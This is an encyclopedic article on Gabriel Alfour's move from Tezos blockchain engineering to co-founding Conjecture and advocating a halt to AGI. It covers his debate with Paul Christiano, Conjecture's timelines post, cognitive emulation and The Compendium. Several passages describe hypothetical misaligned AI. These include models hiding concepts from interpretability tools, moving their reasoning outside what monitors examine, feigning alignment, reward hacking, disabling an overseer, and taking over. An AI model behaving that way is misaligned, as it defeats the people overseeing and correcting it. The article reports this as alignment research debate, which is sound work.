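# Gabriel Alfour's path from Tezos engineering to Conjecture and calls to halt AGI

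## From Tezos software to an AI safety company, up to 2022

Gabriel Alfour, a programmer with a background in theoretical computer science, wrote a programming language and protocol software for the Tezos blockchain. Alfour co-founded the London AI safety company Conjecture in 2022 and later became an adviser to ControlAI, which campaigns on AI policy. In *Gabe Alfour on why AI alignment is hard*, Alfour told Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse that the world needs to prevent the development of superintelligence for at least the next two decades.

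Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. Superintelligence (ASI) means AI that outperforms humans at essentially every task, including research and strategy. Alignment means making an AI system act according to human values. A highly capable system can still be misaligned, because it can be very good at reaching a goal that nobody would have chosen for it. Extinction risk is the possibility that advanced AI leads to the death of all humans. The usual argument for taking it seriously is that if a system's aims differ from people's and it can out-plan everyone who might want to correct it, people may not get a second chance to align it.

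### Tezos and the LIGO language

A blockchain is a ledger kept by many computers without a central operator. Each computer holds a copy and follows the same rules for adding entries. Changing those rules is awkward because a serious disagreement can split the network into two rival chains (a "fork"). Arthur and Kathleen Breitman co-founded Tezos in 2014, and it launched in 2018. According to Fortune (2023), owners of its tokens vote on the future of the blockchain, which the project argues makes forks less likely than on Bitcoin or Ethereum. Teams of programmers write a proposed upgrade, token holders vote on it, and if it passes, the network switches to the new rules automatically.

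Alfour first worked on the programs that run on top of this ledger, called smart contracts. They often control money directly, which makes them hard to write well, according to the LIGO documentation: computing time and memory incur fees, a thief who finds a mistake can steal the assets, and nobody can patch a faulty contract once it is on the Tezos chain. Tezos has its own low-level language for contracts, Michelson. LIGO lets programmers write in a more readable language, which a compiler translates into Michelson.

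Alfour (2019) announced the first public release of LIGO on 13 June 2019 in *Public Launch of LIGO*. LIGO is statically typed, meaning that the compiler checks before the program runs that each operation receives the kind of data it expects. The announcement includes a very small sample contract that stores one whole number and accepts two kinds of message, "increment" and "decrement", each carrying another whole number. The code must specify what happens in each case, and it returns the new stored value along with a list of further operations, which is empty in this example.

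Alfour acknowledged in a footnote that the "beta" would normally be called a pre-alpha, and the post described the type system as "very basic". Planned improvements included having the language track which operations might fail and which other contracts a program could call. Alfour also wanted tools that would let developers estimate a contract's running costs as they wrote it.

According to LIGO's *Origin*, the developers first meant LIGO as a language for building a project named Marigold, and made it a standalone language after the Tezos community took an interest. The name is therefore older than the company Marigold, which says Alfour established it in November 2020. The company was a fully remote team that specialised in functional programming and in testing and developing upgrades to the Tezos protocol.

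There is evidence that Alfour worked with Nomadic Labs, another of the main Tezos development teams, from 2019 at the latest, but it does not show that he was employed there. The 2019 announcement credits George Dupéron and Christian Rinderknecht of Nomadic Labs with helping on the core of LIGO, and mentions plans to submit improvements to Michelson together with Nomadic Labs. Alfour's team and Nomadic Labs were still signing joint announcements as separate organisations in 2022.

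### The Kathmandu upgrade

Kathmandu, the eleventh Tezos upgrade, is a good example of the work. Its most ambitious feature was the optimistic rollup, which moves most of the computing off the main chain and uses the main chain to settle disputes. This addressed a basic limit of blockchains, which is that adding computers makes the network sturdier but no faster if every computer checks every transaction.

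Nomadic Labs' *Why the next generation of optimistic rollups are a game-changer for Tezos* (2022) describes how these rollups work. Users send transactions to the rollup, where dedicated computers called rollup nodes process them. The node operators keep posting commitments to the main chain. Each commitment is a claim about what the rollup's records look like after those transactions. The rollups are called optimistic because the main chain treats each claim as correct by default, without redoing the calculation. Anyone else running a rollup node has a set period to dispute the claim.

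When someone does, the two operators enter a "refutation game". They may disagree about the outcome of millions of computing steps, far too many for the main chain to repeat. Over several rounds, they narrow down where their versions diverge until they reach one small step. (If each round halved the number of steps, a million would come down to one in about twenty rounds.) A virtual machine (a simulated computer) that can output proofs of its own operations then produces a proof for that step alone. The proof is small enough to fit into a block, and the main chain's computers check it. This saves the main chain a lot of computation, but a false claim will stand unless at least one honest party is watching the rollup and objects in time.

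Tezos already had a simpler version. According to Tezos' *History of amendments*, the Jakarta upgrade of June 2022 introduced experimental rollups for transactions only. A challenger had to settle a dispute with a single message to the main chain, and the need to fit the proof into that message limited how complex the rollup's operations could be. The longer game removed this limit, so the new rollups could in principle run any program, at first through WebAssembly, a low-level code format that compilers for C, C++ and Rust can produce.

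When Kathmandu took effect on 23 September 2022, the new rollups were available only on two experimental test networks, according to Nomadic Labs' *Kathmandu is live*. In June, in Nomadic Labs' *From Jakarta to Kathmandu non-stop* (2022), which Marigold co-signed, the teams said they wanted to give outside developers time to build on the feature and report problems before a vote fixed it in place. The rollups reached the main network with a later upgrade, according to Nomadic Labs' *Mumbai is live*.

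It is hard to say how much of this was Alfour's own work, because eight teams and one anonymous contributor developed Kathmandu together. Alfour was one of the people who explained it publicly. Tezos Foundation's *Dive Into New 'Kathmandu' Tezos Upgrade Proposal with Gabriel Alfour of Marigold* points readers to an interview in which Alfour, as Marigold's lead developer, discussed why the rollups mattered for performance, the arrival of WebAssembly, and how rollups might combine with sharding (splitting a chain's work among groups of computers).

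The Tezos Foundation posted that notice on 15 July 2022, when Conjecture was already operating. Endole's *Conjecture Ltd* lists the company's registration date as 9 March, and Conjecture introduced itself to the public on 8 April. Alfour therefore held both roles for at least three months after Conjecture's launch and at least four months after its registration.

The overlap probably began earlier, while the founders were setting Conjecture up. *Let's get Technical with Marigold*, a Tezos Commons podcast episode, introduces Alfour as Marigold's CEO and lead engineer while the Ithaca upgrade was still a proposal. Nomadic Labs announced that proposal on 20 December 2021 and reported the upgrade live in April 2022, so the episode dates from between those announcements. It is not known how Alfour divided the working week, or when the Tezos work ended, except that it was after mid-July 2022. Marigold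 appears among Kathmandu's developers in September, but that team credit does not show that Alfour was still active there.

### The turn to AI

The fullest account of why Alfour moved dates only from July 2025, in a short biography accompanying Clearer Thinking's *Is AI going to ruin everything?* (2025), an interview with the podcast host Spencer Greenberg. According to the biography, fresh out of university Alfour developed a new programming language and founded a successful French crypto consultancy. It names neither, but LIGO fits the first description and Marigold probably fits the second. Alfour had long been interested in AI and expected it to greatly accelerate technological progress. After using GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI released in 2020, Alfour grew increasingly concerned about catastrophic risks from the most advanced systems, started to study the field, and joined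 the online community EleutherAI.

In an entry on Conjecture for the Effective Altruism Forum, Pablo describes EleutherAI as a decentralised collective of volunteer researchers who build large language models and release them openly. People outside the big laboratories could learn how such models work by helping to build them. At EleutherAI, Alfour met Connor Leahy, who later co-founded Conjecture.

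"Even before AI, I was worried about technological acceleration," Alfour told Greenberg in the interview, adding that this differs from how many people concerned about extinction came to the subject. To illustrate the worry, Alfour likes to draw a graph of the radius of the biggest bomb that people can build, or can build for under a million dollars, over time. At some point the radius covers the whole Earth, and Alfour's concern is whether institutions will be strong enough by then to keep anyone from setting the bomb off. Alfour called this a metaphor and said that one could equally think of biological weapons.

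A second thought experiment shows more clearly that Alfour blames institutions more than technology. If someone found a way to build a nuclear weapon for less than a thousand dollars, Alfour argued, a civilisation with good enough institutions would be delighted, because it would immediately think of geoengineering and changing the weather. Ours would be terrified. Alfour thinks technology and the economy have grown enormously while institutions have not kept up, and said that Western countries still run on constitutions from some 250 years ago, designed around travel by horse.

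Greenberg was not convinced by that part. He thought the United States would do better to follow its Constitution more carefully than to discard it, and doubted that people today could write a better one. Alfour conceded that progress comes from improving what exists rather than throwing it out, and that it is "not obvious" that the present could outdo the eighteenth century at designing institutions. But he blamed a loss of ambition rather than a lack of intelligence or science. The late eighteenth century had a movement devoted to building better institutions, whereas today even people who campaign for progress mostly mean technology and growth.

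Asked what good institutions would look like, Alfour said that the full answer was above his pay grade and offered a loose sketch instead. Governments would try a policy, such as a new minimum wage, in one city or state before imposing it on a whole country. They would regularly poll citizens and all the PhDs in a relevant field. Laws and agencies might expire unless someone made the effort to renew them. These proposals show that Alfour thinks institutions lack feedback fast enough to correct mistakes.

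Alfour called AI a "double accelerator". It speeds up technological progress in general, so every dangerous trend advances faster. Once AI systems can do AI research themselves, growth could also come in sudden spikes, too fast for anyone to prevent the harm. Alfour would be "very worried" even without AI that acts on its own, and sees autonomous systems as an additional danger.

The biography and the interview are compatible but differ in emphasis. In the biography, it sounds as if Alfour looked forward to acceleration until GPT-3, while in the interview acceleration was the original fear. Both date from three years after Conjecture's founding, when Alfour had a public case to make, and people tend to remember such changes as neater than they were. GPT-3 seems to have turned a general concern into a particular one, though the general concern may have become sharper in the retelling. Alfour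 does not say in the interview that working on Tezos, which votes on its own rules, influenced how Alfour thinks about institutions. Blockchain comes up there only in passing, when Alfour credits the success of Wikipedia and similar sites to their social rules and not to "web3 prediction market things".

### Conjecture

Leahy, Alfour and Sid Black founded the company, and most of the early staff also came from EleutherAI. In its launch post of 8 April 2022, Conjecture (2022) described itself as an alignment start-up that aimed to "scale alignment research".

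The post gives Alfour no job title. The Human Podcast's *Conjecture Co-Founder & ControlAI Advisor, Gabe Alfour* calls Alfour the CTO (chief technology officer), but it dates from after Alfour began advising ControlAI, so the title may not go back to 2022. The company register doesn't help much either. Endole listed Leahy as the only director in early 2026, Black having resigned in December 2023, but a CTO need not sit on the board.

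The money came from venture capital. The named backers included Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub; the investor Daniel Gross; Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe; the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy; and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed later that year. Arthur Breitman of Tezos was also named. He is the only listed backer with a visible link to Alfour's earlier career, although the post does not say how he came to invest.

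When a safety organisation sells products to please investors, its research may end up serving those products. Conjecture argued that a for-profit company could raise money quickly, and that attracting more investors would make it easier to choose ones who supported its mission. It could then offer alignment researchers security for years at a time. The founders also kept "complete control" of the company, which protects it against investors who want to change course but offers less protection against the need to earn revenue.

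The company planned to research "prosaic" alignment, which means aligning AI built with existing methods rather than waiting for a new theory of intelligence. In one line of work, it proposed treating models like GPT-3 as simulators that can produce many different characters and kinds of text, rather than as agents with goals. The choice matters for safety because it affects whether researchers look for danger in the model's own aims or in whatever it is simulating.

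Another line of research was mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a neural network computes internally. Conjecture wanted methods that would still work on models with many billions of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Its examples included locating and editing a fact stored in a model, and training one language model to label the parts of another. The company also planned to study the history of alignment research for ideas that people had dropped too soon, and to host independent researchers under Adam Shimi, an early staff member.

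Two of Conjecture's policies were at odds with its founders' background. EleutherAI released its models to everyone, whereas Conjecture would keep research private by default and review each piece before publication, in case the information could do harm. The company also meant to train and study state-of-the-art models "without pushing the capabilities frontier", which is harder to do than to promise, since whatever helps researchers understand a model may also help them improve it.

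All this was the company's joint position, which Alfour had endorsed by April 2022, though the post does not identify which founder contributed what. Conjecture generally accepted the scaling hypothesis, the idea that existing kinds of models will keep becoming more capable as they are made larger, with more data and computing power. It thought the first AGI would likely come from modern machine learning. It also assumed "short timelines", meaning that AGI might arrive soon, though it did not yet specify a number of years.

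## AGI within five years and a plan for limited AI systems, 2022–2023

By the end of 2022 Alfour doubted that anyone would solve alignment before AGI arrived. He explained why on 11 December in a Slack discussion with Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group. Christiano had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that score well. Christiano kept asking Alfour for the mechanism behind each worry, which makes the exchange a useful record of Alfour's technical reasoning. Conjecture later published it as *Christiano (ARC) and GA (Conjecture) Discuss Alignment Cruxes*.

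### The argument with Paul Christiano

Alfour thought that AI companies were in a race to the bottom, that alignment is hard in ways people are bad at handling, and that the race left little time to get better at it. Christiano asked what the race would change. Christiano expected 5–50% of total investment to go to alignment, depending on how severe the risks looked. If the risks seemed real but subtle, he expected concern about them to cause three to six months of delay, and in his median bad scenario, one to two years. Alfour expected 1–5% of investment to go to alignment, and thought even that would be hard to measure, because a company's alignment budget might really be "PR to save face if there's a small accident".

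Christiano suspected that the percentages were a distraction, because Alfour would decide that much of the spending wasn't real alignment work. He thought they needed to discuss what Alfour would count as progress. Alfour agreed.

Alfour's main argument was that alignment researchers get too little feedback. "Intelligence", "alignment" and "corrigibility" (roughly, a system's openness to human correction) are too big to experiment on directly. He thinks people are bad at breaking such concepts into smaller ones without a lot of quantitative feedback, and gave psychology, sociology and philosophy as examples.

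Christiano thought the feedback was much better than that. He said researchers can "almost certainly" study reward hacking in the laboratory and measure whether they are reducing it. Reward hacking is when a model gets a high score in a way its trainers did not intend. Deceptive alignment is harder to study, because the model behaves well in training only so that it can pursue other aims later. If it turns out to be a problem at all, Christiano thought there was a more than 50% chance that researchers could study it in advance. Researchers can also test their methods on models that are not yet dangerous. If a safety plan depends on understanding a model's internals, they can check whether they understand the internals of current models.

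Alfour did not expect a model's good behaviour in the laboratory to carry over to the real world. A deployed model might start taking notes on the internet, for example, storing part of what it knows outside the network that interpretability tools examine. Or if a company found an unwanted concept inside a model and trained against it, the model might learn to represent that concept in a form the tools can't detect.

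Christiano answered that researchers can test this too. He said that models change how they represent information all the time, and that if such changes are common, there will be plenty to study before anything goes badly wrong. If Alfour had one special change in mind, he should say when it would happen and why. Alfour said he expected catastrophes to come from such changes, which might not appear early enough to leave time for study. That explains why the change and the catastrophe would come close together, but not why nobody could produce a small version beforehand.

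They then discussed whether AI could help people supervise AI. In Christiano's simplified plan, people use AI assistants to evaluate a random sample of another AI's decisions. If the evaluations are good enough that any action the AI knows people would dislike gets a low reward, training should favour an AI that tries to act well. Alfour offered a counterexample in which the people and their assistant can judge plans only up to a day ahead. The supervised AI learns to plan years ahead and proposes something that would cause harm after that first day, and the supervisors approve it.

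Christiano objected that the story left out the important step, how the planner came to foresee more than its supervisor. Alfour suggested that the planner might search the internet for ways to learn faster, try ten of them and find that the last one works. But a supervisor could use the same technique. They disagreed partly because Alfour had not realised that Christiano meant the planner and the supervisor to be parts of one model, trained on the same data. Christiano seems to have had the stronger argument, because none of Alfour's examples helped the planner alone. But Christiano did not regard the problem as solved. His own research concerned cases in which the planner implicitly understands a plan's consequences and the supervisor fails to use that knowledge when it answers questions.

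Alfour had more success with another worry, that people might align a single model and still lose control of a larger system made of many models, their tools and their stored notes. He feared that AI systems would make discoveries as important as humans' discovery of language, and that these would quickly change what the systems were pursuing. Christiano thought this partly shifted the blame, because if a safe AI builds an unsafe one, something went wrong when people evaluated its plans. But he broadly agreed that RLHF and interpretability do not help much with the risk Alfour described. They also agreed in principle that a model with only "pencil and paper" can do kinds of thinking that do not happen inside the model. Such a system could deliberately disempower everyone without any internal representation of that fact.

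Their last disagreement was about warning signs. Christiano imagined an experiment in which an AI behaves well while an overseer can correct it and then, once it is clever enough, disables the overseer without any earlier failed attempts. He thought evidence like this would persuade the leading companies, which objected to slowing down on the grounds that existing systems posed very little risk, an assessment he shared. Alfour doubted that laboratory demonstrations would persuade anyone, and expected a capable AI to try nothing in the real world until it thought it had enough power to succeed. Even Christiano thought a slowdown of more than one or two years would be hard to get, for institutional and political reasons.

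### "AGI in sight"

Ten weeks later, Conjecture gave a figure for its short timelines in *AGI in sight* (18 February 2023), which put a "significant probability" on AGI in less than five years. The company's website credited the post only to "Conjecture", so its claims are best read as joint ones. Alfour joined the discussion of it on the forum LessWrong, and some of the post's reasoning is close to what he had told Christiano. For instance, the post warns that advanced systems will get harder to monitor because more of their thinking will take place outside the model as they interact with the world.

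As evidence that AGI was close, Conjecture listed recent systems that played games, generated images, transcribed speech and controlled robots. It also said its staff could not think of any remaining obstacle that would last more than six months once people worked on removing it. Conjecture asked readers with technical knowledge to say whether they believed any major obstacles were left, but not to name them.

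Conjecture thought safety was far behind. Nobody knew how to make language models truthful, and researchers were "completely in the dark" about nearly all the decisions large models made. Nobody had predicted what GPT-3 could do, and people were still discovering its abilities more than two years after its release. RLHF had "not worked well so far", and the company expected worse failures as models became more powerful, because stronger optimisation pushes a system towards more extreme cases.

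Meanwhile, the companies were racing. Adept, a start-up, was training a model to use every software tool. DeepMind's mission was to "solve intelligence". OpenAI had helped start the race with GPT-3 and ChatGPT, despite a mission statement that stressed safety. Conjecture knew of no regulation that slowed AGI development and no major laboratory that had publicly shown interest in slowing down.

The post also lists arguments its authors had heard against a slowdown: that it would be better to reach AGI before an authoritarian country does, that stronger AI could help with safety research, or that a big accident would eventually wake policymakers up. It does not rebut them one by one. It advises readers to ask people at AI companies what their alignment plan is and share the answers, which it calls "prosocial" gossip. In the comments on *AGI in sight*, one reader feared that this would become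 a loyalty test in which people with mixed views had to disown the benefits of AGI or be taken for engineers who did not care about safety.

### What readers disputed

The six-month claim drew the most detailed criticism. One reader of *AGI in sight* accepted that AGI might come within five years, and expected it in eight or nine, but called the claim about obstacles "absurdly far off the mark". DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo took at least a year and a half to reach the standard of human professionals. Its protein-structure system AlphaFold took at least three years, and OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota, took at least two and a half, and all three had large, well-funded teams. The reader granted that researchers now had more computing power and could run experiments faster, but argued that these were narrow problems unusually well suited to AI and that a general obstacle could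 easily take longer.

Another reader thought that asking ten authors from the main machine-learning conferences would turn up more than ten well-defined obstacles. Someone else observed that researchers favour problems that produce impressive papers, so visible progress can move at a different pace from progress on the real bottlenecks. Alfour replied that he had strongly upvoted this criticism so that more people would see it and those who agreed could easily say so. His reply did not defend the six-month figure.

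In the comments on *AGI in sight*, Christiano disputed the three earlier pieces of writing that Conjecture had linked to as evidence on RLHF. By his summary, one showed that RLHF makes a model's answers less varied, another showed that it gives models a different personality, and the third mostly referred back to those two before discussing theoretical limits. In his view, none of this showed that RLHF was working badly. He argued that models gave unhelpful or untruthful answers mostly because they failed to predict what people would rate highly, and that this was improving quickly as models became more capable. He nonetheless agreed with Conjecture about future systems, calling RLHF "obviously inadequate" for really powerful models because it cannot constrain a deceptive one and because human raters will eventually be unable to understand the consequences of what a model proposes.

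The request not to name obstacles annoyed several people. One said it created an "unhealthy epistemic environment", since the post made a strong claim and then discouraged readers from giving the details that might refute it. Another defended the request: "If you're wrong, why talk? If you're right, you're accelerating the end." Ben Amitay thought this took caution too far, and wanted a trusted, closed community in which people could speak freely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI safety writer who founded LessWrong, pointed out that the forum was open to the whole world. The request probably had little effect on AI companies, whose researchers would run into the obstacles anyway, but it made Conjecture's claim much harder to check.

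Readers also objected to the statement that AI was superhuman at just about any task with a benchmark. One called it "just a false claim". Another said benchmarks can mislead because researchers tend to choose problems on which they think AI might beat people, and leave out a lot of work that employers still pay people to do.

Conjecture wrote that general AIs already existed but were not yet powerful enough to count as "True AGIs", and did not say how powerful they would have to be. A reader complained that language models already counted as AGI under the broadest definition.

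### The forecast in December 2026

The five years end in February 2028, so the forecast has about fourteen months left. It may never be proved wrong, because "significant probability" could mean 20%, and AGI would then have been more likely than not to miss the deadline. Making the forecast in 2023 looks more reasonable now than it did then.

The strongest models work as agents and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities, whose software checks every step of a proof, certified it the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting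 group, sharply shortened its timelines that month. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) reports that all its authors think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That is a higher bar than AGI, so their odds on AGI by Conjecture's date should be higher.

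These are still predictions, and the main evidence for them is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. If they are even roughly right, the 2023 claim about timelines was good, and the reader who expected AGI in 2031 or 2032 probably expected it too late.

The six-month claim has held up less well. Carl Feynman, who had worked in AI on and off since 1979, commented on the post that he knew of at least one real obstacle. He later said he meant the "agency overhang", the gap between the knowledge language models contain and their ability to act on it over many steps. Companies have since closed much of that gap, but it took them longer than six months. Adept was already working on it in February 2023, by Conjecture's own account, and agents took years to become good at day-long tasks.

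Neither claim implies the other. If several obstacles each take two years and different teams work on them at the same time, AGI could still arrive within five years. If each takes six months but they have to be solved one after another, ten obstacles would take the full five years. Progress since 2023 looks more like the first case, with large efforts on many problems at once, so Conjecture may have underestimated how long each obstacle would take and still be right about the date.

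Alfour had made a bolder prediction of his own in the discussion with Christiano. He said he would be "very surprised" if people built something like a generalist agent, able to learn new things and interact with the real world, and nobody pushed it into runaway self-improvement that killed everyone. Whether current agents meet that description depends on how well they must learn new things, but they do act in the real world and many people use them. The longer this continues without a catastrophe, the worse the prediction looks, at least as a claim that disaster would soon follow general agents.

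### Cognitive emulation

"AGI in sight" expressed little hope of fully solving alignment. It recommended working on narrower problems with faster feedback, such as "ensuring the boundedness of AI systems". Later in February 2023, Leahy and Alfour set out a plan for doing this, called cognitive emulation, which became Conjecture's main safety proposal.

Leahy and Alfour wanted an AI system whose limits its builders would know before they switched it on, just as engineers know what load a bridge will carry before any traffic crosses it. As Conjecture had complained, nobody knew GPT-3's limits in advance, because people discovered its abilities only by using it. Leahy and Alfour wanted to trade some of the power of such models for that knowledge.

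They proposed to do this by restricting AI to human-like reasoning. Suppose a company wants a system to review contracts. If it trained one large network to read a contract and give a verdict, nobody would know how the network reached that verdict. A cognitive emulation would work through steps a human lawyer would recognise, such as listing the obligations, checking the dates and looking for conflicts. Language models might carry out individual steps, but each would do a small job whose result people could read. If the verdict was wrong, someone could find the step that had failed. People also have long experience of how human thinking goes wrong, so a system that thinks similarly should fail in more familiar ways.

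The plan fits a worry Alfour had raised with Christiano, that a model's thinking would move into notes and tools where interpretability researchers could not follow it. A cognitive emulation deliberately puts much of the thinking outside the network, in a form that people can inspect. But his argument also applies to the plan. If harmless models can combine with their tools into a dangerous system, then checking each step is not enough, and the builders need a way to establish the limits of the whole system. The language models inside the steps also remain opaque, and the reasons a model writes down may not be the ones that produced its answer.

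A system that has to reason in steps people can follow will probably also be slower and less capable than one without that restriction. Conjecture itself believed that the leading companies were racing, and a safer design does little to prevent a catastrophe if they keep building the more powerful kind.

Conjecture kept working in this direction, and its roadmap for 2025 and beyond used the term "cognitive software" for AI that developers build more like ordinary programs, with parts they can understand and results they can trace to their origin. This is closer to Alfour's earlier work than most alignment research is. LIGO's compiler checked contracts before anyone ran them, and cognitive emulation applies similar caution to AI. The new problem is much harder, however, because a compiler works with exact rules and nobody has written down comparable rules for human reasoning.

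## The public case for stopping AGI, 2023–2025

Leahy and Alfour (2023) published *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* in October 2023, eight months after "AGI in sight". In it, they accused many of their allies in AI safety of privately wanting AGI progress to stop while publicly asking for something milder.

### Honesty and compromise

The two had discussed a halt with safety researchers, investors and politicians. They said too many of them believed that stopping would be best but wouldn't happen, and that anyone who asked for it would sound extreme and lose influence over more achievable policies. These people therefore thought it better to ask for the achievable policies, avoid outright falsehoods and keep quiet about the rest.

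Leahy and Alfour called this lying, because they count any concealment as a lie if it predictably leaves people with false beliefs. They also thought it was bad strategy, because respected experts who stay silent help keep the Overton window narrow, limiting which policies people can raise in politics without being dismissed as extreme. Leahy and Alfour said people had often told them they were a minority voice, since most of the safety community seemed content for AI development to continue. Each person's silence therefore made it harder for the next person to speak.

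Their main example was the responsible scaling policy, in which a developer tests its models for dangerous capabilities and promises to pause if a model crosses a set threshold before the matching protections are ready. Anthropic had adopted one, and Christiano's group ARC presented the idea as a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. Leahy and Alfour thought such policies made the race look safe, and wrote that "the loudest silence" came from Christiano.

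Leahy and Alfour wanted everyone who agreed with them to say publicly that in a saner world AGI progress would already have stopped, and that continuing means a more than 10% chance that everyone dies. ARC and the funder Open Philanthropy could begin with a press release. Safety staff at the AI companies would repeat the message, followed by the companies' leaders, and all of them could coordinate against whoever kept racing. Leahy and Alfour admitted that people who spoke up would suffer for it personally at first.

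At almost the same time, Christiano (2023) wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that the safest action in an ideal world would be to pause immediately until people were better prepared. He supported scaling policies anyway, because the world was not united behind a pause. He thought that if only the West stopped, development might move to laxer countries, and that if chip production continued, progress could be faster once the pause ended. He also thought very good policies, backed by international regulation, might cut the risk tenfold, but accepted that private companies causing even a 1% risk of extinction could hardly call themselves "responsible".

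One commenter on Christiano's post called the tenfold estimate "wild" and expected even a strong international treaty to lower the risk of catastrophe only from about 60% to 50%. Christiano replied that a good policy would force a much longer pause if alignment turned out to be extremely hard.

Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy was blunter, writing in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that if it were up to him, the world would pause now. Karnofsky, who disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president, also backed scaling policies, reasoning that a promise to pause under certain conditions could win a much bigger coalition, including people who think the risks are small or far off. He worried, though, that people might mistake his lack of advocacy for opposition to a pause.

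These two statements partly support the accusation. Two influential people did think a pause would be best in an ideal world, and both said so explicitly after others pressed them. But both also had serious reasons for asking for something else, and they kept asking for it after stating their preference openly. That is hard to reconcile with the charge that such people were "lying for personal gain".

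A commenter on Leahy and Alfour's post defended compromise by comparing it to a minimum wage campaign. Someone who wants $20 an hour may campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, and this is honest as long as they don't hide that they would prefer $20. In the Alignment Forum comments on *Lying is cowardice, not strategy*, a reader who was friendly with several of the groups under attack doubted that they held the belief they were accused of hiding, since many of them thought that measures short of a pause could bring the risk below 10%. The reader guessed that well-run scaling policies could bring it below 5% if a regulator required them.

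Others thought that speaking out could backfire. One argued that climate scientists had helped their cause by saying that climate change was real, and that pressing them to endorse "degrowth" had hurt it. Another said that newcomers to Washington can spoil a good proposal. If congressional staff decide they are not serious, an established group that brings a similar idea six months later has to overcome that impression. This reader still wanted policy experts to be more open, and suspected that by all staying inside the Overton window they were stopping it from moving. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a published dialogue, a participant called OliviaJ agreed that when people hide their beliefs, they make honesty harder for everyone else, but she thought the words "lying" and "cowardice" were off. She used to have "a very similar rant", but had grown more sympathetic to people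 who work with government since moving to Washington.

*On lies and liars*, a follow-up probably written by Alfour alone, defended the vocabulary. It defined lying as conveying "anti-information", which predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker believes. Under this definition, omissions count and lies can be accidental. Some lies are justified, such as lying to a murderer who asks where your friend is hiding. A reader asked who has to be able to predict the effect. It can't be the speaker, or nobody could lie by accident, and it can't be the listeners, because they would then discount what they heard.

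More worryingly, the follow-up also argues that honest people can "consistently lie" by repeating arguments their group has polished over the years to deflect criticism. That surely happens, but this idea lets Alfour dismiss almost any sincere disagreement from inside an organisation, and the author concedes that it applies to any group.

The definition allows compromise, because the $15 campaigner misleads nobody if listeners also know about the $20. Some readers who disliked the post's tone suggested something similar, that organisations state both what they would ideally want and what they are asking for now. This demand is much milder than the title implies, and it is the most defensible part of the argument.

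### The Compendium

The 2023 post mostly took the case for a halt for granted. Leahy and Alfour set it out in 2024 in The Compendium, an online book written with Chris Scammell, Andrea Miotti and Adam Shimi. It is a joint work, and its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers make AI systems by training them with ever more data and computing power, and do not understand in detail how the results work.
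2. This will lead to AGI, which will speed up AI research. A system about as capable as all of humanity could then move beyond every human scientific frontier within weeks or months.
3. People could not control such a "godlike AI", because powerful entities control weaker ones. It would not have to be hostile, only to pursue goals that differ from theirs.
4. Nobody is close to knowing how to give it the right goals.
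5. OpenAI, Anthropic and their competitors are racing anyway, and governments are inclined to wait for proof of harm before they act.
6. The public and governments therefore have to stop the race before anyone builds AGI.

The case depends most on the claim that alignment is far off. If developers knew how to align a superintelligence, people might survive even a fast and careless race to build one. The authors think that alignment requires finding out what people want, reconciling the wishes of different cultures and religions, and predicting the consequences of actions, which would take better science in every technical field. They don't expect AI to do this work for us, because people would still have to check it, which they compare to preschoolers reviewing the work of a million Einsteins. One reader expected it to be more like smart scientists reviewing somewhat smarter ones who have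 to reveal all their unfinished thinking. The case therefore depends almost as much on how suddenly AI improves.

Readers most criticised the step from AI gaining power to human extinction. The authors compared godlike AI to humans, who have driven many animals extinct, but one reader pointed out that humans have also built zoos and nature reserves. Another noted that generals could overpower civilian governments and mostly don't. A third thought AI systems might gain wealth and influence lawfully. In reply, someone argued that millions of copies of one model could coordinate much more easily than soldiers, because they share nearly the same values. That makes a takeover easier to imagine, but it does not explain why an AI with slightly wrong values would do more harm as it grew stronger, which is what one reader most wanted to know. The authors acknowledged that several people, especially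 technical readers, had found this part too thin, and said they were working on it.

They were less apologetic about the tone. The prologue says that if you do nothing, "evil triumphs", and a reader warned them that this makes AI developers sound like people who want to cause harm. They replied that the adversarial tone was deliberate, and that they would wait to see whether it put readers off.

The Compendium was meant to be a living document, and readers soon suggested corrections. It had compared the electricity used to train a modern AI to what up to 1,000 American households use in a year. A reader calculated about 3,800 households for Meta's Llama-3-405B, so the Compendium had understated its point. It had also said that the cost of training GPT-2 fell from $43,000 in 2019 to $20, but the first figure was for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and the second for one with 124 million.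 Training the larger model now cost about $250, so the cost had fallen by a factor of about 170, not more than 2,000. Its authors promised to check the electricity figure and correct the GPT-2 comparison.

A selective quotation from Anthropic was more serious. The authors accused the company of breaking its promise not to speed up AI capabilities when it released a state-of-the-art Claude model. A reader supplied the rest of the passage, in which Anthropic said it had held back the first Claude and began releasing it once the public state of the art had nearly caught up. The promise seems to have been about publishing research methods. The same reader objected that companies with scaling policies are not waiting for harm, since they set the thresholds in advance.

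Another reader was struck that the book ends by warning that humanity may die out and that nearly everyone is handling the problem wrongly, then advising people to post on Twitter and talk to their friends. The reader questioned whether someone should leave a good job in technical safety for that. One author admitted that they had cut a section at the last minute on how the civic advice "all adds up to preventing extinction", because they couldn't explain this well enough in time. They said the advice was mainly for newcomers and that a second version should suggest bigger projects. ControlAI's Direct Institutional Plan later gave supporters a more specific task, which was to ask lawmakers to back a ban on superintelligence.

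### Why passing tests is not enough

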